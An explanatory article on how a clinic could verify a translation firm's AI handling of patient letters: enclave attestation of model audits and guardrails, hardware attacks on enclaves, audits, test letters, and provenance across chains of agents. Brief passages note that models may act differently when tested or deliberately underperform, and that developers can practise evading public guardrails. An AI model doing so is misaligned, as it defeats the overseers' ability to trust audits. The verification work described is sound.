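Under third-party skill attestation, a firm can pass a test with one model and then switch to another. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by running the test inside an enclave. The auditor uploads its encrypted test and the firm uploads its model, so neither has to show the other what it uploaded. The enclave then publishes the score in a public log, with hashes of the model and the test. Later, a second enclave loads the model for customers and stops if the model's hash differs from the one in the log.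 Each response comes with evidence that links it to the prompt, the model and the model's score.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The team compressed the model to fit in memory and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They also ran the compressed model on the same type of processor without an enclave, and the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU).

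| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Running the language model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as running it on a GPU. Most of that gap comes from using an ordinary processor, and the enclave only about doubled the cost. The paper reports a cost of 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure matches the processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with enclave support to cost as little as five times as much as GPU inference.

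For the clinic, speed would matter more than price. A 400-token translation in this enclave would cost about two cents but take more than three and a half minutes, compared with two seconds on the GPU. That delay may be acceptable for a letter that has to wait for a human reviewer anyway.

A good score may also miss faults, because a model could behave differently when tested. Schnabl and colleagues mention one such case, models that deliberately underperform in tests. The clinic must also trust the maker of the enclave, which is Amazon in this prototype.

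An attested audit covers a model, but a firm may want to show that it applies a safeguard to each request. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this for guardrails, which are programs that check an agent's actions or answers and block unacceptable ones. The enclave first loads a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail, and the hardware measures the wrapper. The enclave then loads the developer's private agent as secret input, and the wrapper controls everything that goes in or out. The signed evidence contains the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the user's request and the agent's response.

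The team tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. To simulate cheating, they changed the guardrail's code 10 times, the evidence 100 times and the response 100 times, and the checks caught every change. Guardrail checks and responses took 25–38% longer than without an enclave. The server cost 18.5 times as much because the enclave needs much more memory, but the increase was only from $0.0104 to $0.192 an hour, or from about $7.50 to $138 a month.

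Llama Guard 3, the guardrail for harmful content, missed 46% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. A guardrail's code has to be public for users to check that it ran, but this also lets a dishonest developer practise getting past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against presenting proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

In their design, data also left the enclave whenever the agent called its language model, GPT-5.1, because those calls went to an outside service. The public code specifies which services the agent contacts, so a clinic could see that its letter would be sent to that service, but it would have to decide separately whether to trust the recipient.

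Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, already uses attestation at scale. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. The device encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it, and Apple publishes that software for outside researchers to inspect. Schnabl and colleagues compare the openness of their design to that of Private Cloud Compute.

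Apple makes the phones that check the evidence, the chips that sign it and the servers that produce it, so it never had to agree on a format with another company. Its users still trust Apple for all three. The public log mainly makes it risky for Apple to run different software in secret. A translation firm doesn't control the clinic's software and would need the clinic to build its own checks.

### When the firm owns the server

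Attestation assumes that the machine's owner can't access the keys that sign the evidence. Birkholz and colleagues require this in many cases, because an owner with the keys could forge evidence. In 2025, researchers showed three times that someone who can open the server may be able to defeat its protections with cheap equipment.

| Finding | Reported cost | Assumption that failed | Makers' reply |
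|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | An enclave's memory stays protected from someone who can reach the motherboard | Outside the threat model |
| WireTap | About $1,000 | Encrypted memory reveals nothing useful to someone who can observe it | Outside the threat model |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | The same, on newer servers, and the attestation keys stay secret | Outside the threat model |

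The cost figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers discovered the attack with the University of Birmingham. The figure for WireTap is from The Hacker News (2025), and the one for TEE.fail is from SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same design choice. The processor encrypts identical data at the same memory address the same way each time, so patterns remain visible. A proper fix needs new hardware, which Sakurai doesn't consider realistic as of 2026.

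TEE.fail matters most here because it exposed the attestation keys. With such a key, an attacker can sign evidence about a program that isn't running. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a demonstration in which researchers produced evidence with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest trust level. SecurityWeek reports that the keys also undermine Nvidia's GPU protection, so an attacker could run AI work outside any enclave while appearing to run it inside one.

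The chip makers don't dispute the findings. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD will not provide mitigations. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* takes the same position on the type of weakness behind Battering RAM. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that enclaves are supposed to cover.

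How much this matters depends on whom the clinic wants protection from. If it worries about hackers who break into the firm over the internet, the makers' position is reasonable, because those hackers can't open the server. But if the server is in the firm's office and the clinic worries about the firm itself, the makers have excluded the attacker the clinic is trying to check. The equipment probably costs less than a month of a human reviewer's wages.

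Attestation would still have some value in that case, because the firm could no longer keep letters just by leaving a logging option switched on, perhaps by accident. It would have to tamper with its own hardware, which takes skill and is hard to explain as an oversight.

A better solution is for the firm to rent an enclave in a large cloud data centre, where it has no physical access to the server and the cloud company has little reason to help it deceive the clinic. But ordinary attestation shows what code is running, not where, so the firm could claim to use the cloud while running the program in its office.

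Sakurai's TEE Anchor closes this gap using each processor's unique identifier. The cloud company signs a certificate for the identifier of every server it runs. The clinic's verifier checks the evidence as usual, then compares the identifier in it with the one in the cloud company's certificate. A stolen attestation key doesn't help the firm pass off its own server as the cloud company's, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from. The extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel processors.

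AMD and Intel have similar schemes, though AMD's is mainly for cloud providers and Intel's covers only Intel's own processors. In all these schemes, it matters who signs the certificate. If the translation firm signs, the certificate would confirm that the server belongs to the firm, and the clinic wants to avoid such a server. If the cloud company signs, the clinic relies on that company's physical security and staff. KU Leuven's researchers say data centre maintenance workers could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace.

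### Old firmware as a downgrade of the evidence

Attackers can exploit some weaknesses without physical access, and makers can fix these with a firmware update. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a flaw that let a malicious host forge attestation reports on AMD servers. AMD released updates for three generations of processors, according to *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* (Tom's Hardware).

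An update doesn't protect the clinic if the firm being checked decides whether to install it. The firm can keep the ability to forge evidence by leaving its server as it is. Its evidence is then weaker than it looks, even though the chip is genuine and the signature is valid. A verifier that checks only the signature and the program's measurement will miss this rollback of the evidence.

The clinic's required minimum should therefore include a firmware version. This is possible because, as Sakurai explains, attestation keys change with every update to the trusted part of the system. A verifier can refuse keys that belong to an old version. AMD also lists a "Platform Info Bit" beside some fixes, for example in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, and verifiers can look for that flag in the evidence. (AMD issued those fixes even though the attack required physical access and fell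 outside its threat model.)

Raising the minimum version on the day an update appears would cut off honest firms that need time to install it. With a seven-day grace period, a clinic that sends 40 letters a day could send 280 to a server with a publicly known flaw. The clinic could use its human translator that week for letters that contain a diagnosis. No minimum version helps against TEE.fail, because the forged evidence came from machines with current firmware.

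The other side may also provide no evidence. Mihalcea's draft calls for a secure way to discover whether the other side supports attestation, and for "graceful fallback" if it doesn't. Fallback is sensible for adoption, but a firm could claim that its attestation service is down and ask the clinic to continue without it. Birkholz and colleagues start from a safer default, in which the relying party doesn't treat a system as compliant until it has a satisfactory attestation result. They also suggest giving reduced access to systems that can't provide one. For example, the clinic's agent could send such a firm only its public leaflets.

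A firm with several types of server might also offer evidence from the weakest type. The clinic should list the server types it accepts, as it would list accepted signature algorithms.

### Audits, zero-knowledge proofs and test letters

Most firms can't offer attestation yet, and it can't verify the promise about human approval anyway. An auditor can check things that measuring a program can't, by interviewing the reviewers, counting how many letters each one handles, and looking for copies in backups and email. But the auditor observes the firm on only a few days a year, and the firm usually knows the dates in advance.

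Good records make an audit more useful. *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions* (Mih, 2026) proposes records of agents' actions that both organizations sign. With such a record, the firm couldn't later deny that it had agreed to delete a letter as a condition of accepting it, but the record wouldn't show whether the firm had deleted the letter.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove mathematically that they ran a computation correctly, without revealing its secret parts. The firm could use one to prove that a particular model produced a translation while keeping the model's parameters private. The clinic wouldn't have to trust a chip maker or a cloud company, so none of the hardware findings would apply.

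The obstacle is the amount of computation that proofs for AI models require. Schnabl and colleagues describe these proofs as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach, and Jin and colleagues call them prohibitive. If a proof took 1,000 times as long as a two-second translation, the clinic would wait about 33 minutes for each letter. Both papers cite proof systems from 2024 or earlier, so proofs may require less computation now.

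A zero-knowledge proof is useful for showing which model did the work, but the clinic worries mainly about the data. The proof wouldn't help with the storage promise even if it were free and instant, because the firm has to read the letter to compute the translation and the proof, and it can make a copy first. An enclave avoids this problem because it can receive a letter that the enclave's owner can't read.

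The clinic can also test the firm without its cooperation, by mixing made-up letters with real ones. To test for human approval, it could include a dose that no doctor would prescribe and see whether anyone asks about it. Suppose the firm skips the human check on a share $p$ of its letters, and that a reviewer always notices the dose and the software never does. The chance that $n$ test letters expose the firm at least once is

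$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If the firm skips one letter in ten, 10 test letters have a 65% chance of exposing it, and 20 have an 88% chance. These figures rest on generous assumptions, because a careful reviewer can miss a wrong dose, and a good language model may well notice it, which would let the firm pass without using human reviewers. The firm may also recognize the test letters and treat them with special care.

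Test letters work much less well for checking claims about storage. The clinic could invent a patient with an unusual name and watch for the name to turn up elsewhere. If it does, the clinic has strong evidence that someone kept or shared the letter, but the clinic learns very little if the name never appears.

| Method | Stores nothing | Passes nothing on | A person approves | What the clinic has to trust |
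|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Good evidence if all the work stays in the enclave | Good evidence about where the program sends data | Weak | The chip maker, the code's reviewers and whoever can open the server |
| Audit | Fair, at the time of the visit | Fair, at the time of the visit | Fair | The auditor |
| Zero-knowledge proof | None | None | None | The mathematics and the software that checks it |
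| Test letters | Only if something leaks | Only if something leaks | Some | That the firm can't recognize the tests |

For letters that contain a diagnosis, it makes sense to combine daily attestation of the software with an occasional audit of the people.

### Sending less, so that less depends on the promise

The clinic can reduce the harm from a broken promise without verifying anything. It can treat letters much like the appointment reminders, whose names and dates it fills in after translation. Its software could replace the patient's name with a placeholder, remove the address and hospital number, and turn dates into intervals such as "14 days after the operation". Any copy the firm kept would then contain a diagnosis but no name.

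The clinic has to remove names and other identifying details before it sends the letter. If the firm removes them on arrival instead, the clinic has to trust yet another promise. The clinic's software will also miss some details, particularly in free text, where a doctor might mention that the patient runs the bakery by the station.

Removing names may not be enough for small groups. Suppose the clinic has 200 patients who speak Somali, and a letter mentions a disease that affects one person in 2,000. On average, only 0.1 of them would have it, so the language and the diagnosis together almost certainly point to one person. The clinic might have the firm translate the standard paragraphs and give the sentence with the diagnosis to a human translator, though the two parts may not fit together well.

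The clinic could run a translation model on its own computers and send nothing out. It would then need its own Somali-speaking reviewer, which may be the service it wanted from the firm. Otherwise, the clinic should remove what it can from every letter, even when a firm's evidence is excellent. This takes little effort and still protects patients if the enclave, the auditor or the cloud company turns out to be less reliable than the clinic thought.

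## Keeping restrictions and provenance intact when work is passed on

Suppose the clinic has checked the translation firm's evidence and sent it a letter to translate. The firm's agent finds an unfamiliar drug name and sends the sentence to the terminology company, whose agent looks the drug up in a database that a fourth organization runs. The work has now made three hops.

The clinic's deletion note reaches the database only if the firm's agent and the terminology company's agent both pass it on. Information also has to travel back, because the clinic wants to know which words in the finished letter came from the terminology company.

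### Identity stops at each hop

A2A agents identify themselves when they connect, but their messages don't carry the identity of the user or client. Lotfi and colleagues found no field in the protocol for the original requester, no record of the agents a task has passed through, and no signed token to connect the two. The database therefore receives the identity of the terminology company's agent when it logs in, but no information about the clinic or the firm.

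The gap also affects requests sent back up the chain. An A2A agent can pause a task to ask for authorization, and each agent in the chain can pass that request back towards the person who started the task. Suppose the database needs a licence key. The request travels back through the terminology company and the firm, and a clinic employee sees it as a request from the clinic's own agent. The employee can't tell which organization wants the key or how many agents will handle it. An agent in the middle could keep the key and reuse it later.

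Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed token that identifies the original requester and every agent since, either as a core field of the protocol or a standard extension. An agent that asks for authorization would have to attach this token. The key should work only at the database and only for the agent meant to use it. They want these rules in the protocol because the protection fails if any agent in the chain ignores them.

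Even a well-informed employee would have no standard way to grant a narrow permission. AGNTCY points out that A2A doesn't define what an authorization covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. AGNTCY's engineers sketch a token that would contain the task number, the permitted action, the resource and the chain of agents, but AGNTCY doesn't issue such tokens yet. An A2A request also has no field for the skill the client wants, so a policy check can't compare that skill with the permission. AGNTCY suggests letting clients declare the operation in an extension, provided the declaration can only narrow what the client was already allowed to do.

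### How Eon added what was missing

Eon, the cloud data company, ran into the same gaps when it moved three agents out of its main service and connected them through A2A. Its definition of an "active customer" can differ by team and region, so the right answer depends on who is asking. Without knowing who that is, the remote agent would answer as a generic service account.

Eon's engineers put the user's name in the conversation identifier, a field meant for grouping related tasks. The remote agent extracts the name and reads the data with that user's access token. The engineers explain in the Agentic AI Foundation report that this works because Eon runs both agents. The clinic doesn't run the terminology company's agent, and A2A doesn't tie a conversation identifier to whoever created it. If the firm wrote "clinic" in that field, the terminology company would have no evidence for it beyond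 the firm's claim.

Provenance was the biggest gap Eon found. An answer such as "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week" is of little use to a colleague who can't check where the number came from. The engineers wrote an extension that returns a structured record alongside the text. No registry explains what an unfamiliar extension means, so the receiving software has to support it in advance. A clinic that wrote its own provenance extension would have to persuade the firm, the terminology company and the database's operator to add support before sending the first letter.

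### A nested record of who acts for whom

OAuth, the login standard that many A2A agents use, has a format for part of this record. An authorization server issues access tokens, which a program shows to a service to prove what it may do. Under IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an agent can exchange the token it received for a new one that works at the next service. The new token can include an `act` field, which identifies the agent acting for someone else.

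After two exchanges, the database might receive a token with these contents:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.health.example",
  "aud": "https://drug-database.example",
  "sub": "clinic",
  "act": {
    "sub": "terminology-company",
    "act": { "sub": "translation-firm" }
  }
}
```

The terminology company is acting for the clinic, and the translation firm acted before it. If the database accepts the issuer as a trust anchor, it can verify that the issuer signed this record.

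However, the standard requires the database to consider only the token's main entries and the current actor when deciding on access. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the database could log the translation firm's name but couldn't refuse the request because the firm was involved.

The record can also lose a step within the rules, because RFC 8693 allows impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the original party and not the agent that requested it. If the firm's exchange worked that way, the database would receive a shorter chain with a valid signature and couldn't tell that the firm had taken part.

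*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that RFC 8693 has no common rules for building, extending or checking a chain of actors over several token exchanges. The draft offers two levels of evidence. At the "declared" level, the authorization server vouches for the chain. At the "verified" level, each agent also signs a proof of its own step, and the token carries a running value that depends on the earlier steps. An auditor can check the proofs later if the organizations kept them.

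The draft also lets organizations limit how much of the chain each recipient sees. The translation firm may not want to reveal its customers and suppliers to the database. But if the token shows only the current agent, the database can't base any decision on the earlier ones.

An agent joins the chain only when it sends something to the next hop, so the database, which receives the request and passes nothing on, would not appear. An optional signed acknowledgement could fill that gap. Even a complete chain wouldn't show what each agent did with the text, because the draft doesn't cover the safety of message contents.

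*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a separate way to represent delegation consistently across several token formats. Both proposals are drafts, so the clinic can't assume another organization's login server supports either.

### Tokens that work for only one sender

An ordinary access token works for anyone who has a copy. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes how to tie a token to its sender. The authorization server links the token to the client's public key when issuing it. With every request, the client signs a fresh proof containing the time, a unique number, the address it is contacting and a hash of the token. The service rejects the request if the key in the proof doesn't match the key linked to the token.

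This would help with the licence key that an agent in the middle could keep. If the database issued its permission as a sender-bound token for the terminology company, the translation firm couldn't use a copy of it.

At the third hop, the database can use the DPoP proof to verify that the sender holds the right private key. The proof doesn't cover the message or contain anything about earlier agents, so it would stay valid if an agent deleted the clinic's note before sending the message. DPoP protects the permission from theft, but the organizations need another mechanism to protect the restriction and the provenance.

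### Mandates the original party signs

AP2, the payments protocol for shopping agents, passes the shopper's own terms from one party to the next in mandates, which are signed statements of what the shopper permits. In the version Google published in September 2025, an intent mandate could set limits for a purchase the agent makes alone, such as a maximum price. A cart mandate covered the exact items and their price. A merchant or payment company several steps away can check the shopper's signature instead of relying on an agent's summary.

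The clinic could sign its deletion note in the same way. At the third hop, the database could then verify that the clinic wrote exactly these terms, as long as it had a reliable copy of the clinic's key. But the signature doesn't help if the firm leaves the note out, because the database then receives what looks like an ordinary request from the terminology company.

Mandates are easier to enforce for payments because a payment company can refuse to move money without one, leaving an agent that drops the mandate with nothing. The drug database has no such reason to ask for the clinic's note, since the terminology company pays it either way. For a deletion mandate to work, the organizations receiving the text would have to agree to reject any that comes without one.

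### What email learned from signed chains

Mailing lists have caused a similar problem in email. When a list adds a footer to a message, the sender's signature no longer matches, and the recipient's server may reject a genuine message. The translation firm would cause the same problem by cutting one sentence from a letter the clinic had signed as a whole.

Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) tried to solve this by having each intermediary vouch for what it received. IETF's *RFC 8617 on The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol* (2019) gave it experimental status. An intermediary that takes part adds three numbered entries to the message:

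1. The results of its checks when the message arrived, such as "the sender's signature was valid".
2. A signature over the message as it looks when it leaves.
3. A signature over the ARC entries so far, which makes it hard to alter an earlier intermediary's results unnoticed.

A recipient can verify all these signatures and still not know whether to believe the recorded results. A dishonest intermediary could take a forged message, record that the sender's signature was valid, and sign that record correctly, so the recipient also needs to know which intermediaries are honest.

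Red Sift's *IETF calls for end of ARC experiment* attributes ARC's disappointing outcome to the lack of an internet-wide reputation system. Adams and Levine (2026), in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, recommend that "disparate senders and receivers" no longer rely on ARC. Their April draft would pass the lessons from ARC on to DKIM2, the planned successor to the signatures that email senders use now. Some in the email community disagree with the verdict, and some blame poor guidance for the slow uptake.

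Signed actor chains for agents could fail for the same reason. If the clinic's agent finds its own partners, it will often receive a validly signed chain of companies it can't judge. Such chains are more useful within a health federation that has admitted every company in the chain, or among a few firms and suppliers the clinic has already checked.

A simpler solution for the cut sentence is for the clinic to sign each sentence separately, together with the deletion note. The terminology company could then verify the sentence and its restriction together. The firm could still retype the sentence and send it without the signature or the note, so this helps only if the terminology company requires the clinic's signature.

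### Labels that disappear on the way

Photographs and videos have the most widely known provenance labels. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for Content Credentials, which are signed records inside a file. A record can list the camera or AI model that produced a picture and the edits made afterwards. It also contains a hash of the picture, so software can detect a later change.

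Platforms often strip provenance records, for example when they compress uploaded pictures. They may do this without a bad motive, as may have the companies whose security devices removed email encryption. Most pictures never had a record, so a missing one proves as little as a missing signature on an agent card.

Each extra handover gives a label another chance to disappear. Suppose, for illustration, that each hop keeps a label 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it survives five hops is

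$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77.$$

If the clinic sent 40 letters a day through chains of this length, about nine would lose their deletion note. For 95% of the notes to survive all five hops, each hop would have to keep about 99% of them. Real losses probably aren't independent, because if one supplier's software doesn't support the note, every letter that passes through it loses the note, while other chains may lose none.

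C2PA also allows a copy of the record to be stored separately, where software can find it through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the picture. The firm could similarly give the clinic a signed record for each translation, filed under a hash of the finished text. The record would list the model, the reviewer and any wording from the terminology company. If the clinic refused translations without a record, a missing record would stop the work instead of going unnoticed. The clinic would still depend on the firm to fill in the record honestly.

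### Macaroons: a restriction inside the permission

The clinic's note is easy to lose because the letter is just as readable without it. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes an access token whose restrictions are hard to remove. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a condition and pass it on, but removing a condition makes the macaroon useless.

The clinic would keep the letter on its own server and give the firm a macaroon that grants permission to fetch it. The macaroon contains an identifier, a list of conditions and a signature. The clinic computes the signature with HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a text into a short code. Nobody can produce the right code for a text without the key, or work out the key from the code.

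The clinic starts with a secret key $K$ and an identifier $id$. Each condition $c_i$ then produces a new signature $s_i$, with the previous signature as its key:

$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, id), \qquad s_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i).$$

Only the last signature goes into the macaroon. For one letter, this could work as follows:

1. The clinic adds $c_1$, "letter 4417 only", and $c_2$, "before 6 p.m. today". It sends the firm the identifier, both conditions and $s_2$.
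2. The firm wants the terminology company to see only one sentence. It adds $c_3$, "sentence 12 only", and computes $s_3 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_2, c_3)$. It passes on the identifier, all three conditions and $s_3$, but not $s_2$.
3. The terminology company asks the clinic's server for sentence 12 and shows the macaroon.
4. The server computes the whole chain again from $K$. If the result matches $s_3$ and all three conditions hold, it returns the sentence.

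Suppose the terminology company deletes $c_3$ to get the whole letter. The server computes the chain from the two remaining conditions and gets $s_2$, which doesn't match the $s_3$ in the macaroon. To pass the check, the company would have to replace $s_3$ with $s_2$, which it can't calculate from $s_3$. Adding a looser condition, such as "before 8 p.m.", doesn't help, because every condition has to hold.

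The server also refuses a request if it can't confirm one of the conditions, including one it doesn't recognize. By contrast, an agent that doesn't recognize an optional A2A extension can continue without it. If the agents in a five-hop chain mishandled conditions as often as they lost labels, the clinic would get about nine refused requests a day instead of nine letters without a deletion note.

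The firm still has $s_2$, so it could pass its own broader permission to the terminology company. Adding a condition to a macaroon restricts the companies that receive it afterwards, but not the company that added the condition. To control whom the firm can bring in, the clinic has to include a suitable condition from the start.

### Conditions that an outsider has to confirm

Some conditions concern facts the clinic's server can't check by itself. Birgisson and colleagues handle these with third-party caveats, which require fresh proof from someone else. The clinic could use one to demand that every company that fetches text has a valid "no retention" mark from an accreditor:

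1. The clinic picks a new secret key $R$. It encrypts $R$ and the requirement so that only the accreditor can read them, and puts the result in the macaroon. It adds a second encrypted copy of $R$ that its own server can open later.
2. Before fetching the sentence, the terminology company sends the accreditor its encrypted part.
3. The accreditor checks the company's mark. If it is valid, the accreditor uses $R$ to make a second macaroon, which might work for only five minutes and from one network address.
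4. The terminology company links the two macaroons by hashing their signatures together. This prevents a dishonest server that receives the second one from using it elsewhere.
5. The clinic's server recovers $R$ and checks the signatures and conditions of both.

The terminology company needs its own proof, even if the clinic has never heard of the company. The firm can't meet this requirement for the company, because the accreditor limited the firm's proof to the firm's address. The firm can also require proof from an outsider it chooses, even if the clinic has no relationship with that outsider.

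Macaroons take very little computing. Birgisson and colleagues' Python code took 16 microseconds to create one, 55 to add a condition and 96 to check the macaroon. The main drawback of macaroons is that only the service that created one can verify it, because verification requires $K$ and anyone with $K$ could also change the conditions. This doesn't matter when the clinic serves its own letters, but the database couldn't use the clinic's macaroon to check who started the task.

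A version with public keys would let anyone verify the permission. Birgisson and colleagues considered it slow because each handover needs a new key pair. In their tests, making an RSA key pair took 54 milliseconds and one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds. For a clinic that sends 40 letters a day, public keys would add only a few seconds of computing.

López-Alt reviewed the cryptography separately in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (2013), defining what a secure macaroon must guarantee and studying several designs. According to Birgisson and colleagues, that work also showed that the encryption in third-party conditions must detect changes as well as hide the contents.

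The practical obstacle is that macaroons have no standard, which Madden (2024) lists among the reasons not to use them. The clinic and the firm would have to agree on the format and the exact meaning of "sentence 12 only". Madden also shows how to build OAuth tokens as macaroons that express fields such as the expiry time as conditions. A service that queries the login server about such a token gets the strictest expiry time and doesn't need to process the macaroon itself.

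The methods differ most in what happens when an agent in the middle leaves something out:

| What travels | What the database can verify at the third hop | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain deletion note | Nothing | None |
| Nested actor record | The issuer's account of who acted | The chain looks shorter but still valid |
| Proof for a sender-bound token | The sender holds the right key | The request fails |
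| Signed mandate | The clinic's exact terms | None, unless the database requires a mandate |
| Macaroon condition | Nothing, because only the clinic can check it | The clinic's server refuses the request |

### Text that has already left the clinic

Once the firm has fetched a letter, neither a label nor a macaroon controls the firm's copy. The firm can paste the sentence into a new message and send it to anyone. "Delete after translation" wouldn't work as a macaroon condition, because the translation happens after the clinic's server has decided whether to hand over the text.

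A macaroon's time limit stops later requests but doesn't erase data that was already fetched. The clinic can also cancel a permission early by deleting $K$, which disables every macaroon that other companies derived from it, including those the clinic never knew about. If the clinic discovers on Tuesday that the firm keeps copies, it can protect the letters nobody has fetched yet, but not the ones fetched on Monday.

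*Confidential Agent Messaging*, an August 2026 IETF draft, finds that existing protocols carry no machine-enforceable limits on how a recipient may use data. To keep such limits attached to the data, it proposes a signed envelope with a stated purpose and an expiry date, which agents exchange in end-to-end encrypted sessions over A2A. An outsider can't open the envelope or remove its terms. But a translation agent has to decrypt the text to translate it, and from then on, enforcing the expiry date depends on the agent's software. The clinic would need attestation or an audit to find out whether that software deletes the text.

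The clinic can still reduce how many copies circulate. Its contract could require the firm to pass on permission to fetch a single sentence, or just the drug name, instead of sending the text. The clinic's server would then have to be available whenever a supplier needed to fetch something, and an outage would delay translations.

In return, the clinic's own server would record which company fetched which sentence, so the clinic wouldn't have to rely on agents in the middle for provenance. If the firm's record for a finished letter listed the terminology company as a source, but the server had logged no request from that company, the clinic would know to ask how the company got the text.
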